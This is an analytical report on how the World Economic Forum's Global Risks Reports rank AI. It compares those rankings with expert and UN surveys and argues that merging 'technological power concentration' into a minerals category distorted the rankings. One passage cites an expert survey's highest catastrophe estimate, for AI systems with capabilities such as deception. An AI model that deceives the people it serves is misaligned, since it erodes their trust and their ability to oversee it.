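AI had ranked tenth in the previous Barometer, but the two ranks are not directly comparable because Allianz called the category "New technologies" in 2025 and gave AI only as an example. The high rank also reflects expectations more than losses so far. According to Allianz's *AI Risk*, confirmed AI-related losses are still limited, and AI would not rank among the most significant causes of loss on claims data alone.

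AI experts are much more worried about the near future than the Forum's respondents are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts about the following five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts spread probabilities across five levels of harm, which avoids the Forum's confusion of severity with likelihood.

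If governments and companies take no further measures, these experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattack or weapons design. Even with practical safeguards, the chance stayed above 10 per cent for five risks.

Those numbers are less alarming than they sound, because the definition of a catastrophe includes not only more than a million deaths but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, roughly the damage from one very destructive hurricane. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. People who agree to take part in a long study of AI risks are probably also more worried about them than other AI experts. Even allowing for this, the experts' answers are hard to reconcile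 with the view that AI is one of the least severe risks of the next few years.

A United Nations survey released in September 2026 covered 1,300 people in 155 countries who are not AI specialists. Concern about AI and other frontier technologies had risen sharply since the first such survey in 2024. According to allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), AI-related risks entered the top ten in Europe and Northern America. Respondents also had little faith that international institutions could cope. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) reports that AI and frontier technologies ranked 24th out of 28 risks for preparedness.

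The Forum's severity scores for AI show no such increase between 2023 and 2025. Opinion may have shifted after the Forum's survey closed. The difference may instead come from the questions, since the UN asks separately about likelihood, severity and timing, and groups AI with other new technologies.

### Progress since the survey closed

The 2026 edition's respondents finished answering on 22 September 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The following month, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent.

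A system that can do a job does not necessarily cause harm, and companies may take years to reorganize their work around such systems. But this change in ability came well within the two-year period for which more than half of respondents rated AI at 3 or lower.

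## What happened to technological power concentration?

The World Economic Forum's 2024 report ranked technological power concentration 12th over both the two-year and ten-year periods. The following year, the Forum merged this risk with a category about minerals and other materials, and has not ranked it separately since. The later rankings therefore can't show whether respondents have become more or less worried about a few companies or states controlling AI.

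The series ended just as concern seemed to be growing. The World Economic Forum reported in the 2024 edition that the risk had risen 17 places in the two-year ranking, more than any other risk, including misinformation. It had revised many names and definitions that year, so changes in wording may explain some of the rise. Business respondents ranked the risk eighth in the two-year ranking, and academics appear to have ranked it tenth. None of the five respondent groups placed it in their top ten in the ten-year ranking.

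### The argument about AI

The 2024 edition's definition of the risk listed three possible causes: the failure of antitrust regulation, too little investment in innovation, and state control over key technologies.

The World Economic Forum linked technological power concentration to AI because developers of large AI models need advanced chips and a lot of computing power, and a few companies dominate the supply of both.

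| Stage | Market shares in the 2024 edition |
|---|---|
| Machines that print circuits onto chips | ASML (Netherlands) 90% |
| Design of graphics chips usable for AI | Nvidia (United States) 95% |
| Chip manufacturing for other companies | TSMC (Taiwan) 56%, Samsung (South Korea) nearly 12% |
| Cloud computing | Amazon (United States) 32%, Microsoft (United States) 22% |

The manufacturing and cloud figures cover all uses, not only AI, so they are a rough guide to who controls AI. The Forum gave no market shares for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. It said only that early signs pointed towards concentration, and considered the market for finished applications much more competitive.

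The Forum expected this concentration to last even if governments intervened. High initial costs, scarce talent and private stores of data all favour established companies, which can also extend their lead by using their AI to make the next breakthrough. Regulation might help them too, because a licensing system for advanced AI would improve oversight but make it harder for new companies to enter the market. The same chapter lists licensing among the proposed solutions to AI's dangers, but the Forum does not say how to resolve this conflict.

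It described several kinds of harm. If banks and public services all depend on the same few models or a single cloud provider, one weakness could disable many of them at once. Dominant companies could set prices and decide how much privacy people get. Data from a fitness tracker, for example, might help an insurer discriminate against less healthy customers. Governments that depend on these companies may also let them shape the rules, or accept that local users are responsible for a faulty system's errors.

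The World Economic Forum also worried about individual owners. In the introduction to the chapter, its *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024) raised the possibility that AI would put the technology's "concentrated owners" in charge. Many respondents were more concerned about unelected people holding technological power than about governments holding it. The Forum cited the use of civilian satellites in the war in Ukraine as an example of what one person or company might do alone.

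When the Forum asked respondents which risks lead to which others, only technological power concentration and cyber insecurity stood out as causes of harm from AI.

### What the merger removed

When it merged the categories, the World Economic Forum also reclassified the risk from technological to economic. The table compares the merged category's definition, which the Forum kept for 2026, with the two earlier definitions it replaced.

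| Part of the definition | Technological power concentration (2024) | Concentration of strategic resources (2024) | Merged category (2025 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a few hold | critical technological assets, capabilities or knowledge | strategically important resources and materials | strategically important resources, with minerals, materials and technologies as examples |
| Who holds it | individuals, businesses or states | the same | the same |
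| What they can do | control access to key technologies | control access and dictate prices | control access and dictate prices |
| Named causes | failed antitrust regulation, too little investment in innovation, state control | none | none |

The merged definition is almost the same as the old one for minerals and materials, with the word "technologies" added. It drops capabilities and knowledge, although much of an AI company's advantage may lie in its staff's know-how. It also drops the three causes, so it no longer points respondents towards monopolies or state control.

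The new definition also makes power over prices part of the risk. This fits a country with most of the world's supply of a metal better than it fits AI. A company could offer its AI cheaply to everyone and still gain enormous political influence, one of the Forum's main worries in 2024.

The Forum gives no reason for the merger in its list of changes to the survey, though it does explain some of the other changes. For instance, it added online harms because of trends in technology and renamed chronic health conditions to make the entry clearer.

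### A rise of 12 places that depends on the baseline

The World Economic Forum reported that the merged category had risen 12 places over two years, from 24th to 12th, and described this as one of several "sharp upticks" in concern about economic risks. But 24th was the old rank of the minerals and materials category. Technological power concentration, the other half of the merger, had ranked 12th, the same as the merged category.

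The same thing happened with "lack of economic opportunity or unemployment". The Forum reported that it rose 17 places to 13th, measured from unemployment's old rank of 30th. The entry's other predecessor, "inequality or lack of economic opportunity", had ranked sixth. The table shows both cases. The Forum published the two rises, and the other two changes are calculated from its rankings.

| Entry in the 2025 edition | Two-year rank in 2025 | Predecessor and its rank in 2024 | Change |
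|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of strategic resources and technologies | 12 | Concentration of strategic resources, 24 | up 12 |
| | 12 | Technological power concentration, 12 | none |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 13 | Unemployment, 30 | up 17 |
| | 13 | Inequality or lack of economic opportunity, 6 | down 7 |

The new entry combines two earlier ones and differs in scope from both, so neither is the right baseline. A merged entry should rank about as high as the more worrying of its parts, since a respondent who fears one part has reason to rate the whole entry severely. The merger would therefore have produced a rank of roughly 12th even if nobody had changed their mind.

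The ranking of crime supports this explanation. In the 2025 edition, the Forum added cybercrime to its entry on crime and illicit economic activity, and the entry rose 17 places to 11th. In the 2026 edition, the Forum moved cybercrime back to cyber insecurity, and the crime entry fell 12 places to 23rd. Opinion about crime may also have changed, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the entry rose when its definition widened and fell when it narrowed.

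These three entries had the largest two-year rises in the 2025 edition, and the Forum had widened all of them that year. The next largest rise, for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards, was only eight places.

The ten-year ranking mostly avoids this problem because the two earlier categories, technological power concentration and strategic resources, ranked 12th and 13th in 2024. The merged category ranked 13th in 2025, which suggests little change from either.

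### The merged category in 2026

In the 2026 edition, the merged category fell three places to 15th in the two-year ranking and rose two places to 11th in the ten-year ranking. Government respondents and people aged 50 to 59 both ranked it tenth over ten years. Only 124 people from government took part, so their ranking is particularly uncertain.

The two-year fall is small enough to be due to chance. It also partly reflects changes in the ranking of other risks, since four entries (economic downturn, online harms, lack of economic opportunity or unemployment, and censorship and surveillance) moved ahead of the merged category, while crime dropped behind it. The ten-year rise is also small, though the Forum counts it as part of a general increase in concern about economic risks.

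Even if both moves were real, they could not be attributed to AI. The Forum notes that governments had recently aimed sanctions, such as export controls and investment bans, at sectors including AI, chips and rare earths. A respondent worried about rare earth supplies and one worried about the power of AI companies would both express their concern by rating the same entry. Concern about one could rise while concern about the other fell, leaving the rank unchanged.

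Some evidence suggests that respondents no longer associate the merged category with AI. The Forum's 2026 report maps the 13 risks that respondents connected most closely with the AI category. The map includes inequality, cyber insecurity and supply-chain disruption, but not the merged category. Two years earlier, technological power concentration was one of only two risks that stood out as causes of AI harm. The Forum leaves weaker links off such maps, so some respondents may still have made the connection, but the change is what one would expect if most now read the merged category as being about minerals and trade.

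### What the Forum still says about control of AI

The World Economic Forum has written less about who controls AI since 2024. None of the six themes it explored in depth in the 2025 edition is about market power in technology.

The 2026 edition's chapter on AI covers technological power concentration again, but mostly in terms of who benefits from AI. The World Economic Forum reports that 27 per cent of working-age people in North America use AI, against 9 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa, and that only a few AI data centres are in developing regions. It expects this to shift economic power between countries over the next decade. It also warns that if AI approaches general human ability, society could divide into those who control the AI infrastructure and those who depend on it.

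This is a serious concern about concentrated power, but it leaves out much of the 2024 argument. The 2026 chapter does not examine which companies dominate each stage of the supply chain or how regulation might protect those companies. In 2024, the Forum said competition policy would need to adapt to generative AI. Its 2026 AI recommendations include public investment in digital infrastructure and wider access, but not competition policy.

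### Was the merger reasonable?

There is a fair case for combining the two risks. AI chips require minerals, and a government can restrict exports of either to put pressure on a rival. The World Economic Forum itself included raw materials as a stage in the AI supply chain. Respondents rated the two risks about equally over ten years, and the questionnaire was already very long.

But the merger saved respondents little time. Keeping the two entries separate would have made the list 34 risks instead of 33, adding two severity ratings to each respondent's 66.

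Respondents also distinguished between concentrated technological power and concentrated resources. They ranked the two risks 12 places apart over the two-year horizon. At the average spacing in that part of the list, this is a difference of about 0.3 of a point, roughly five times the expected error in such a difference. They also favoured somewhat different remedies, with 64 per cent placing global treaties among the most promising ways to deal with concentrated resources, against 50 per cent for concentrated technological power. The Forum seems to have seen a difference too, since it had added the resources entry as a separate risk only the year before.

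On balance the merger was a mistake, because it ended the only ranking that directly measured concern about who controls AI and shortened the survey only slightly. The Forum may be able to recover some of that information. In the surveys for the 2024 and 2025 editions, it asked anyone who gave a risk the highest rating which aspects of it concerned them most. If it published those answers for the merged category, readers could see whether the most worried respondents were thinking of minerals or technology.
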